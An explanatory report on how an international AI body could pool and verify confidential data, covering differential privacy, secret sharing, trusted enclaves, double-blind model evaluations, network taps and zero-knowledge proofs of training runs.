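Differential privacy is easier to apply to data on AI users, because there are millions of them and each contributes little. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that groups chatbot conversations, picks keywords for each group and has a language model write a summary. Because the grouping and the choice of keywords are differentially private, the privacy of the summaries does not depend on a model removing names.

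By November 2026, researchers had applied Urania to Nano Banana, Google's image generator. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) explains that they could not look at the conversations or the images, some of which showed users or their families, so they studied summaries of groups instead. Ordinary AI-written summaries may be less safe. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from them.

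An international body could use such a system to learn how often people ask models for help with, say, cyberattacks. The guarantee would protect each user but not the developer, whose total number of conversations might be a trade secret.

The table compares five statistics that an AI body might publish, with invented figures and ε = 1.

| Statistic | What the noise hides | Standard deviation | Worth publishing? |
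|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 users asked for help with a cyberattack | One user | 1.4 | Yes |
| 200 incidents | One incident | 1.4 | Yes, if developers' own counts are not secret |
| 200 incidents | A developer with up to 60 | 85 | No |
| 800,000 H100-equivalents at 5,000 small operators | An operator with up to 1,000 | 1,400 | Yes |
| 100 units of compute worldwide | A developer with up to 50 | 71 | No |

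Adding noise would protect universities and small companies well. For the few large developers whose records are most valuable, the secretariat would have to either add so much noise that the published total is useless or accept a weak privacy guarantee.

### Would governments accept altered figures?

Noise causes the most trouble when a figure is close to a legal limit. In September 2022, Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the New START limit. If the published figure had included just enough noise to hide one warhead at ε = 1, it would have been over the limit about 18 per cent of the time. If Russia had really been one warhead over, the figure would have been at or below the limit equally often. The noise could therefore lead to false accusations of cheating, and a government that did cheat could use it as an excuse.

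Members would also have to trust the secretariat to draw the noise fairly. If only the secretariat knew the exact figure, it could keep redrawing the noise until the published number suited an ally.

The closest evidence of how governments react comes from the United States, where Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy. The case was later dropped. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the technique at the bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, stating that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies." The agencies must instead make figures less detailed or, as a last resort, withhold them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban also covers swapping.

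Bureau officials defended the order in August by arguing that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to the people who use them. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the officials offered anecdotes but no robust research. It also cites leaked plans that present the order as a pretext for dropping questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. The order shows how easily a government can turn against noise, but not necessarily that noise itself loses a government's trust.

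The ban also had drawbacks. The bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of its main yearly household survey. Abowd, by then a former official, predicted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that most political mapmakers would find the next census's less detailed figures unusable. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which collects confidential data from companies, had been "poised" to add noise but switched to aggregation and rounding. It says this lets it publish more than before.

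Data suppliers may see noise differently from readers of the results. Twelve American states share employment records with the Census Bureau under agreements that require the bureau to add noise, and it is honouring them until it can renegotiate. AI developers might well ask for the same condition.

Even in 2020, the Census Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. An AI body could likewise use exact figures to check compliance with treaty limits, publish ranges where the exact figures are too sensitive, and add noise only to statistics that have no bearing on whether a government is in breach.

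## Can totals be computed without anyone seeing the separate figures?

Rounding, delay and noise protect contributors from people who read the published statistics. But the secretariat still holds the exact figures, and a hacker or a bribed employee could copy them. Secure multi-party computation avoids this risk for some tasks by letting several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Cryptographers proved in the 1980s that any computation can, in principle, be done this way, and adding five numbers privately takes only pencil and paper.

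### One figure, three shares

The five invented developers have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units of compute. Country 1, Country 2 and the secretariat, which distrust one another, each run a server. They do all arithmetic modulo 1,000, which here means keeping only the last three digits of any sum.

Alder picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, in this case 317 and 882. It then works out the third number that brings the sum to its own figure:

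317 + 882 + 841 = 2,040, which is 40 modulo 1,000

Alder sends one of these three "shares" to each server, and the other developers do the same with their figures. This is called additive secret sharing.

| Developer | Figure (secret) | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 317 | 882 | 841 |
| Birch | 25 | 604 | 153 | 268 |
| Cedar | 20 | 92 | 477 | 451 |
| Dogwood | 10 | 738 | 561 | 711 |
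| Elm | 5 | 255 | 36 | 714 |
| Sum, modulo 1,000 | 100 | 6 | 109 | 985 |

Each server adds up its own column and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 6 + 109 + 985 = 1,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000, the correct total. The secretariat takes part without ever holding a list of the developers' figures. Real systems use a much larger modulus, because with 1,000 a true total of 1,100 would look the same as 100.

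### Servers that collude or cheat

If Servers 1 and 2 secretly combine their shares, they learn that Alder's first two shares add up to 199 modulo 1,000. Alder's figure is 40 if the third share is 841, 41 if it is 842, and so on, so every figure remains possible. The two servers therefore learn nothing except the total, which everyone will see. More computing power would not help them, because there is no code to break. All three servers together could reconstruct every figure, and so could a spy who intercepted all three deliveries and broke the encryption protecting them.

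Other designs are easier to defeat. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains the general idea with ten people in a circle who want to know their average salary. The first adds a random number to their salary and tells the result to the next person, who adds their own salary and passes the sum on. When the sum returns to the first person, they subtract the random number. But the people on either side of anyone in the circle can work out that person's salary by comparing the sum one of them passed on with the sum the other received.

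A server can also cheat by changing the answer. If Server 3 announced 995 instead of 985, the total would come to 110, and the other two servers could not tell. A common defence uses a secret check number, say 37, which the servers hold only as shares. They also hold shares of each figure multiplied by 37. If the correct total is 100, the second total should be 3,700, or 700 modulo 1,000. To pass off 110 as genuine, Server 3 would have to raise the second total by 370, but it does not know the check number. Real protocols replace 1,000 with a very large prime number, so that a guess is almost certain to fail.

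This check does not stop a server from withholding its sum. Server 3 could wait for the other two sums, work out the total for itself and then go silent. A different way of splitting figures, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented in 1979, prevents this. Alder hides its 40 as the starting height of a line with a random slope. With a slope of 7, the line has heights of 47, 54 and 61 at distances 1, 2 and 3, and each server gets one height. Any two servers can draw the line and read off 40, but one height alone fits every possible starting point. (Real systems do this in modular arithmetic too.)

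If Server 3 drops out, the other two can still compute the total, but they could also secretly reconstruct every developer's figure. With three servers, the members have to choose between protecting against two servers that collude and against one that obstructs. Five servers would give some protection against both, because any three could compute the total and any two would learn nothing.

### Questions other than "how much?"

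Each server can add shares without talking to the others. Multiplying two hidden numbers, a and b, takes some communication. The servers prepare shares of two random numbers, r and s, and of their product. They then reveal a − r and b − s, which look random to everyone, and use the identity

ab = (a − r)(b − s) + (a − r)s + (b − s)r + rs

The first term is public, and each server can calculate its share of the others by itself. The servers can do any other calculation by combining additions and multiplications.

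For example, the servers could check whether any training run went over a treaty limit. They would compare each hidden run size with the limit, one binary digit at a time, which takes many multiplications. The result for each run is a hidden 0 if it complied or a hidden 1 if it did not. Adding up these results would reveal the number of violations. If the members want to know only whether any run broke the limit, the servers can subtract each result from 1 and multiply the answers. The product is 1 if every run complied and 0 if at least one did not.

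Checking declared chips against a manufacturer's sales requires matching two lists. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 50,000 chips to a country that declares 30,000. The totals differ by 20,000, but comparing serial numbers might show that only 28,000 chips are on both lists. In that case, 22,000 of the chips sold are undeclared, and 2,000 of the declared chips came from somewhere else.

The two sides could scramble their serial numbers with a public formula and compare the results. But serial numbers follow patterns, so either side could scramble every possible number and look up the other's list. Private set intersection prevents this with a secret key:

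1. The manufacturer chooses a key for a scrambling function.
2. The country and the manufacturer jointly scramble each declared serial number. The country gets the scrambled version but never sees the key, and the manufacturer never sees the serial number.
3. The manufacturer scrambles its own list and sends it to the country.
4. The country looks for scrambled numbers that appear on both lists.

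This basic version gives the answer to the country under suspicion, but for verification the secretariat needs it. Other versions reveal only the number of matches and could send that number to the secretariat. Google has used one to count how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. The fastest protocols can match millions of entries in a few seconds. But a match shows only that two lists agree, so a country could hide that it had passed chips on to someone else by copying their serial numbers from old invoices.

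The servers could also count how many developers had seen the same kind of incident. For each item on a standard list, a developer would enter 1 if it had seen that kind of incident and 0 if it had not. It would split each entry into shares, and the servers would add up the entries. To stop Elm from entering 50 and causing a false alarm, the servers can check that each hidden entry x satisfies x(x − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. They could also be programmed to release only counts of three or more.

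Engineers are turning this kind of counting into an internet standard. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies one method for general statistics and another for finding entries that many people have submitted. The second could reveal a new kind of incident that nobody had thought to list. Both methods keep individual entries hidden as long as at least one server is honest. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a companion protocol, which was still a draft in October 2026.

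### Where people have used it

In the longest-running example, Boston University has worked with the Boston Women's Workforce Council since 2015 to measure pay in Boston. The council's member employers were unwilling to hand over raw payroll data, so each one adds huge random numbers to its pay totals for groups such as men and women. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers from all employers and passes on only the sum, which the university subtracts from the combined disguised totals. This is secret sharing with two shares, so the university and the third party could together uncover any employer's figures.

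The 2017 study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16 per cent of the area's workforce, and found a wider gender gap than official statistics had suggested. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the latest round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11 per cent of the workforce. Women earned 21 cents less per dollar than men in 2023 and 12 cents less in 2025, while the racial gap grew from 27 to 31 cents. A Massachusetts law signed in 2024 requires employers with at least 100 employees to submit pay data, and the state chose the university to build the platform for the statewide reports.

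The MIT project is closer to an AI incident store, because it pools information that companies are embarrassed to share. Its system, SCRAM, encrypts figures in a way that lets a central computer add them up without decrypting them. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents to the first trial in 2020. Each company then had to use its own secret key to help decrypt the result. Three kinds of security failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: poor defences against malware, communication over unauthorised ports, and poor management of activity logs.

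In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 firms with combined revenues of over $23 billion. The firms rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported every incident since January 2021 that had cost more than $5,000. They reported only four such incidents in two and a half years, with total losses of $580,000. The researchers used the totals to build a formula each firm could use to estimate its own risk privately.

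Statistical agencies have mostly used such methods in trials. In 2015, Estonian researchers linked ten million tax records to half a million education records to study whether students who worked were more likely to graduate late. The US Department of Education later reproduced part of its report on student aid without the two units that held the data showing each other their records. Georgetown's Massive Data Institute's *A Federal Government Privacy-Preserving Technology Demonstration* reports that the results were accurate. One analyst with little programming or cryptography experience ran 123 experiments in 4.8 hours of computing time. Both units belonged to the same department, however, so the trial tested the software more than it tested cooperation between rivals.

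The most ambitious recent project is JOCONDE, a shared system for European statistical offices. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, designed it for the EU's statistical office over two years, finishing in March 2026. The work produced a full specification, a legal analysis and a small prototype, but no working service. In the United States, America's DataHub invited proposals in *Secure Multiparty Computation* (2025) for a pilot that would combine government and private data on household income. The pilot is meant to produce at least one new statistic, along with the legal agreements needed to produce it.

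These projects show that the method works at useful scales and can make reluctant companies willing to contribute. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would withstand cheating by a determined state, because none of them involved hostile governments or participants whose answers could expose them to sanctions.

### False inputs and revealing outputs

Secret sharing hides false figures as well as true ones. If Dogwood reports 5 units instead of 10, the servers will compute a total of 95, and every check on the arithmetic will pass. Honest mistakes are also harder to trace. If Birch types 250 instead of 25, the total jumps to 325, and everyone can see that something is wrong, but nobody can tell whose figure to question.

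MIT's team ran into both problems. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that one firm in the first SCRAM trial had formatted its data wrongly, which may be why Reynolds and colleagues count six firms in that trial and MIT News counts seven. Every firm in the trial said it had blocked unauthorised ports, yet failures there were among the costliest. The researchers took this to mean that even well-developed defences can fail. Some firms may instead have overrated their defences, but the researchers could not check this because they could not see the individual answers.

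The 25 firms in the later study were surprised that the reported losses were so low. Several suggested that firms willing to take part were more careful than most. Some firms might also have left incidents out, and the totals cannot show which explanation is right.

Automatic checks can catch some errors. *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) explains that JOCONDE can run agreed data quality tests on the hidden inputs. A test that rejected any developer's claim of more than 100 units would catch Birch's mistake but not Dogwood's lie, because 5 is a plausible figure. To catch the lie, the servers need a second source, such as the manufacturer's sales records or a figure signed by someone other than the developer.

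The method also doesn't hide what the totals themselves reveal, so the usual tests for safe totals still apply. For example, the output of the study of 25 firms showed that two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000, that a third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000, and that the three had lost $580,000 together. Anyone could work out from these figures alone that the largest loss was between $265,000 and $500,000. Reynolds and colleagues chose $450,000 for their risk formula.

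The firm with the second-largest loss could make a much better estimate. If it had lost $80,000, it could subtract that and the third firm's possible losses from the total. The largest loss would then have to be between $450,000 and $495,000.

The output also broke the losses down by the security measure that had failed, which narrows the possibilities further. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty fed SCRAM's outputs into a standard optimisation method and showed that they revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty found existing privacy techniques inadequate for so few participants and proposed two new ones. One adds randomness to the inputs by turning each number into a series of yes-or-no answers. The other groups similar values and publishes only a summary of each group.

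Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a separate figure if members can ask repeatedly. Seven well-chosen questions about whether the largest developer had more than some number of units would be enough to find any whole number from 0 to 100. The servers therefore need a rule about which questions they will answer. In JOCONDE, the participants must sign a specification for each task in advance. It names the data, the calculation, the servers and the recipients of the result, and the servers will not run anything else.

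### After an alarm

The method suits an arms control body least when it raises an alarm. Suppose the servers report that at least one training run broke the limit. Nobody knows which run it was, all five developers deny responsibility, and the records that would identify the run exist only as shares. If the servers have already deleted the shares, investigators have no records to examine. JOCONDE, for example, keeps confidential data for as short a time as possible and makes no backups, which is sensible for tax records but would leave an inspector without evidence.

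The members could plan for this in several ways. The servers could calculate the code name of any run over the limit and send it only to the inspectors, who would receive a zero if every run had complied. Or the servers could keep their shares for a year and reconstruct a particular record if an agreed majority of members voted for it. Developers could also keep the original records on their own premises for inspectors to read, but the inspectors would need proof that nobody had changed them since.

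The rules also have to prevent a violator from blocking the answer. In SCRAM, each company has to help unlock the result. In JOCONDE, a participant can host one of the servers and halt a task, which Talviste presents as an advantage. Such a veto reassures volunteers in a survey of wages or cyber losses, but in a treaty it would let Country 2 switch off its server as soon as it suspected that Dogwood was about to be caught.

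Shamir's method removes the veto, but with only three servers Country 2 would have to accept that Country 1 and the secretariat could together read all its data. It might prefer five servers, two of them run by countries that neither side distrusts. Adding servers would increase communication, because servers that compute on shares have to exchange a lot of data. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* describes such systems as usually limited to three or four parties for that reason. Any number of developers could still contribute data.

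### Would a trusted statistician be simpler?

Secret sharing adds very little computing for a plain total, but it requires several independent operators, software that all of them have inspected, and agreement on every detail beforehand. Without it, a statistician who sees the figures can add five of them in a spreadsheet in a few seconds. The IMF protects countries' figures on their currency reserves by letting only four employees see them.

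| | Trusted statistician | Three servers with additive sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks into one computer | May get every figure | Gets random numbers |
| A figure looks wrong | Phones the developer | Notice only if an agreed test catches it |
| Members think of a new question | Can often answer it that day | Need a new specification signed by all |
| One participant walks out | Carries on | Cannot finish if that participant runs a server |

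The lost flexibility matters even when everyone is honest. Boston's gender gap narrowed partly because men's pay had fallen, with their average performance pay down 40 per cent in two years. The sociologist who presented the results said researchers could not tell from the data why this had happened. The fall may only reflect a change in which employers took part, which a statistician with each employer's figures could have checked.

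Talviste, whose company sells this technology, acknowledges that it is difficult to deploy and requires special skills. JOCONDE is meant to spread that work across many statistical projects by having them share one system. The legal work may be harder to share. America's DataHub says that many US statistical agencies lack the resources to resolve the administrative and legal problems of combining government and private data.

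OpenMined's *Bridging Borders, Protecting Privacy* describes a trial of a simpler compromise, in which the statistical offices of the United States, Canada and Italy each kept their data on their own systems. An outside analyst sent in code, and staff at each office reviewed the code before running it and the results before releasing them. This lets people notice odd results and ask follow-up questions, but each office has to trust that the others ran the code properly on the right data.

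For a yearly world total, four trusted employees would probably be enough if the members could agree on whom to appoint. Secret sharing is worth the trouble when the members cannot agree, or when a company would otherwise refuse to report. It best suits routine questions with short answers, such as totals, counts of incidents and checks of chip sales. Analysing a model or its training data would take far more arithmetic, most of it multiplication, and the servers would have to exchange messages throughout. For that kind of confidential analysis, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using a trusted computing cluster or chips that keep data hidden from the machine's owner.

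## Can secure hardware and cryptographic proofs replace trust in the body that holds the data?

An inspector may need to know whether a three-month training run matched its description, or what an unreleased model can do. Secret sharing is too slow to answer such questions, so someone or something has to read the detailed records. A sealed machine could do this in place of the secretariat's staff, or the records could stay with their owner, who would have to prove that they are genuine. Either way, contributors would rely less on the secretariat and more on a chip maker, a guarded building or mathematics.

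### How a trusted enclave works

A trusted enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code on data which the machine's owner cannot read. Suppose State A wants to show that none of its training runs broke a limit, without letting the secretariat read its logs. The method that Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals* would work like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
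2. State A and the secretariat agree on a program that reads the logs and outputs only the number of runs over the limit. Each side builds the program from the same source code and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The host starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it hashes each layer of software as it loads.
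4. State A sends the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes, which is called attestation. The random number proves that the report is new.
5. If the hashes match its own, State A sends its logs through an encrypted channel that only this enclave can open.
6. The program sends the secretariat its answer, such as "0", and shuts down. The chip destroys the memory key.

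Neither the secretariat nor the company that owns the computer ever sees the logs. An enclave slows the work by less than 5 per cent, so it can handle jobs that would be impractical with secret sharing.

Attestation shows which code is running, but someone still has to read that code. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, point out that an enclave does not by itself control what its software sends over the network, and does not protect what the software writes to disk. The enclave also cannot stop the host from switching it off.

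Attackers can also exploit anything that attestation leaves out. After auditing WhatsApp's enclave system, the security company Trail of Bits advised developers in 2026 never to trust unmeasured data. For example, if the treaty limit were stored in a settings file that the chip did not hash, the host could raise it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP without changing the attestation.

Shiina and colleagues built an enclave system that must log the exact contents, recipient and purpose of each disclosure before sending it. The log makes tampering detectable, and logging slowed an AI agent's tasks by only about 0.5 per cent. State A could use such a log to check what the secretariat had received, which is part of what Daley means by filterability.

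### Trials with stand-in and real secrets

AI testing has a similar confidentiality problem. A testing body wants to hide its questions so that the developer cannot train a model on them, and the developer wants to hide the model's weights. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried to keep both secret in a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

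Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public material in place of their secrets. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Each side also supplied a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. After both sides approved the code, an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran the model on the questions, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

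In the trial, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The trial showed that two organisations could jointly approve and run a test this way, but it was weak evidence about security because nobody had a reason to attack the system. It also left the model's architecture visible, and a real developer would want to hide that.

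OpenMined later acknowledged that the trial had not reached the central goal of protecting both sides' real secrets. A test that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 reached that goal. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. One evaluator, the research institute AVERI, used unreleased prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content.

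The evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal. Google supplied the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the model's software was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all the code that handled the evaluators' prompts. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a rival government probably would not.

The test used a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. This matters less for a pooled store, because a year of training-run records would easily fit on one machine.

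### When the host is a rival state

An enclave is meant to stay secure unless the host and the chip maker work together against the user. A company renting computers from a cloud provider can reasonably assume they won't. But a government could pressure both, and the main makers of these chips, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American. China would have to consider whether the US government could obtain the keys.

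A hostile host might not need the chip maker's help to extract the data. *Double Blind Evals* says that someone who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, but it cites a white paper from the chip maker AMD and a Google blog post, not an independent test. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken enclaves. An intelligence service that hosted the machine could take it to a laboratory, work on it for months and practise on identical chips.

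Such a host could read whatever other states had sent to the enclave. Worse for verification, State A could use a stolen signing key to forge an attestation that the agreed program had found no violations, even if the program had never run. The signature would be valid, so the secretariat would have no technical reason to doubt it.

The obvious precaution against a hostile host is to put the machine containing the enclave somewhere that neither rival controls, under guards from both. Ordinary computers in the same room would then be almost as safe from a hostile host as the enclave. The enclave would still help against a bribed technician, but the members would be relying mainly on the guards.

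### Commitments and the neutral data centre

The raw data can also stay with their owner. Suppose Company B keeps a detailed record of each piece of work its chips do. It adds a random number to each record, hashes the result and sends the secretariat the hash. This is a cryptographic commitment, which binds Company B to the record without revealing it. Without the random number, the secretariat could hash every plausible record until it found a match.

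Company B can send one hash instead of millions by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For a million records it has about 20 levels, so Company B can later prove that a particular record was among them by showing it with about 20 other hashes.

The inspectors then pick records at random. They must do this after Company B has committed to all its records, or the company could prepare honest records only for the samples. Company B takes the chosen records to a neutral data centre, which both sides oversee and whose computers have no outside connection. There, agreed code checks the records while keeping them hidden. It confirms that they match the commitments, re-runs the recorded work, and reports whether the result is the same.

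If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Inspectors who sample 3,200 records have a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that has falsified one in a thousand, however many records there are. If it has falsified only one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Large training runs are easier to catch because they take up a large share of a company's work.

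Sampling still requires the model's weights to be in the neutral data centre, because the computers there need them to re-run even one step of training. For a model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. A thief who got into the data centre during a check might steal them, and with them the company's most valuable asset.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that a cheating state could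 evade the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress. Their list of unfinished work includes building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, which a neutral data centre needs.

### Taps on the cables

Commitments show that Company B has not changed its records, but not that the records are complete, so the company could leave out a forbidden run. A network tap provides independent evidence by recording the traffic on a cable.

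*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data connection between an AI data centre and the outside world. A device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the inspected company keeps the traffic itself. When the inspectors choose a hash, the company has to produce the matching data for checking in a separate facility and show that its declared work explains the data.

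Company B might fear that the device was sending the company's secrets to the inspectors along with the hashes. An optical splitter, which needs no processor, copies the light signal on the outgoing fibre so the company can check exactly what leaves. The inspectors might fear that Company B was smuggling out a forbidden model in the timing of its messages or in little-used parts of their headers. The device therefore changes the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers.

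Neither side can be allowed to choose the random numbers alone, so they generate them together in a digital coin flip. Each side picks a number and commits to it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot steer the result.

This design's main advantage over an enclave is that it does not need a chip that both governments trust. It aims to stop anyone from sending the results of a secret training run out through the cables, but it does not directly prevent the run itself, and guards would still have to stop an employee from carrying the results out on a disk. It is still only a design, although Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

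The tap also creates a new archive to protect. Company B has to keep all the recorded traffic, which could include its customers' conversations with its models, for as long as the agreement requires. The secretariat would hold only hashes, but a hacker who broke into Company B could find years of private messages that the company might otherwise have deleted.

Another approach would reveal less about a company's work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing for a particular property. It argues that ordinary use of finished models naturally has this property and that training a leading model cannot have it. If that is right, inspectors could rule out such training without learning what the company was doing.

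### Proving a training run without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Company B could use one to prove that a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP without sending its weights to a neutral data centre. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computing because the prover has to turn every calculation into equations and account for all the intermediate results.

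*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to a 90-day training run, the proof would take about 250 years on the same hardware.

The 2025 assessment by Baker and colleagues was even less encouraging. According to a June 2026 paper that disputes its conclusion, it estimated that proving a training run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the run itself. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Baker and colleagues also thought that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture.

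Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They say their method would keep the architecture secret and estimate that it would add only 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run.

| Extra work during training | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making every calculation exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% |
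| Committing to intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing recent versions of the weights | Under 0.1% |

Most of the difference comes from proving much less. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and training method before the run, and to intermediate results during it. An auditor then picks steps at random. The developer repeats those steps on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the numbers is correct. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of the numbers is about one in 10^20. Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP, so the developer cannot produce a valid proof for a run that exceeds the declared limit.

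The two estimates therefore measure different things. The 2 to 10 per cent figure covers the burden on training but excludes the cost of producing the proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate at a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

The new estimate is also a projection. The largest overhead comes from making results repeatable, because chips normally add numbers in varying order, and rounding then changes the last digits. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, this overhead was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The paper applies that range to a model 58 times larger, whose developer used more than 16,000 chips. The overhead could be higher at that scale, particularly if the model trains on long texts.

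Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list 13 unsolved problems. The most serious is that nobody has produced a cryptographic proof, for a full language model and in the arithmetic that chips use, of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's weights. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the method.

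The first version of the method also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their parameters for each word. Leading developers use all three, so a treaty that relied on this version would miss much of their work. The method needs a network tap, because without one a developer could invent consistent records of a run that never happened.

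For now, a neutral data centre is more practical than zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, makes isolated facilities its tentative first plan and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an option if they mature.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

All these designs depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. On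 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other technology companies had backed a US government call for everyone to switch faster.

Digital signatures are at risk from the day an attacker learns how to forge them. If State A could forge the signatures an enclave uses, it could fake an attestation without touching the chip. Replacing the signature scheme might be slow, because the chip derives its signing key from numbers the manufacturer burned into it. An attacker could also forge backdated documents, such as a chip declaration dated 2025. The secretariat could guard against that by re-signing its existing records under the new standards now and giving every member a dated list of the records' hashes.

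Encrypted files are at risk as soon as someone copies them, even if nobody can read them yet. The secretariat can re-encrypt its own files, but not a copy that a spy took last year. Secret shares carry the same risk if the spy copied each one as it was delivered.

This matters more the longer the information must stay secret. Suppose the secretariat finishes switching to new encryption in mid-2027, and a spy has recorded everything it sent before then. The end date of a 2026 training run will be nearly worthless by 2028, but the address of a small data centre may need protection for 20 years, so it is exposed if the spy can break the old encryption at any time before 2047. Information that must stay secret for that long should stay out of the store, or at least off the network, until the switch is complete.

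The announcement leaves more doubt about zero-knowledge proofs. NIST's post-quantum standards apply to signatures and the exchange of encryption keys, so the companies' assurance does not cover proof systems. Xia and colleagues distinguish proofs based on hashing, which are plausibly safe against quantum computers, from those based on elliptic curves. It is unclear from the announcement whether the new weaknesses affect either kind. If a commitment scheme failed, Company B might be able to substitute a false record after the inspectors had chosen the real one. An AI body should therefore be able to replace any algorithm without renegotiating its treaty.

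The way the two companies disclosed the weaknesses could also strain an international body. They told the US government about them and consulted it on what to make public. If the United States and China had both contributed encrypted records to a pooled store, China would have to wonder whether the United States could read those records.

The table compares the designs by whom a contributor must trust and what it could lose.

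| Design | Who must be trusted | What could leak or go wrong if that trust fails | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on a rival's premises | The chip maker, and the rival not to attack the machine | Everything sent to the enclave; forged results | On sale, but unsuitable for a hostile host |
| Enclave in a neutral place | The chip maker and the guards | The same, but an attacker must first get past the guards | Companies and testing bodies have used enclaves with real secrets; rival states would need a shared site |
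| Commitments checked in a neutral data centre | The guards and the people who approve the code | The sampled records, possibly including a model's weights | Commitments are routine; the jointly secured computers still need building |
| Network taps | The guards at the data centre, and the company to protect its stored traffic | Customers' conversations; a forbidden model could leave undetected | A detailed design; a demonstration device might take months |
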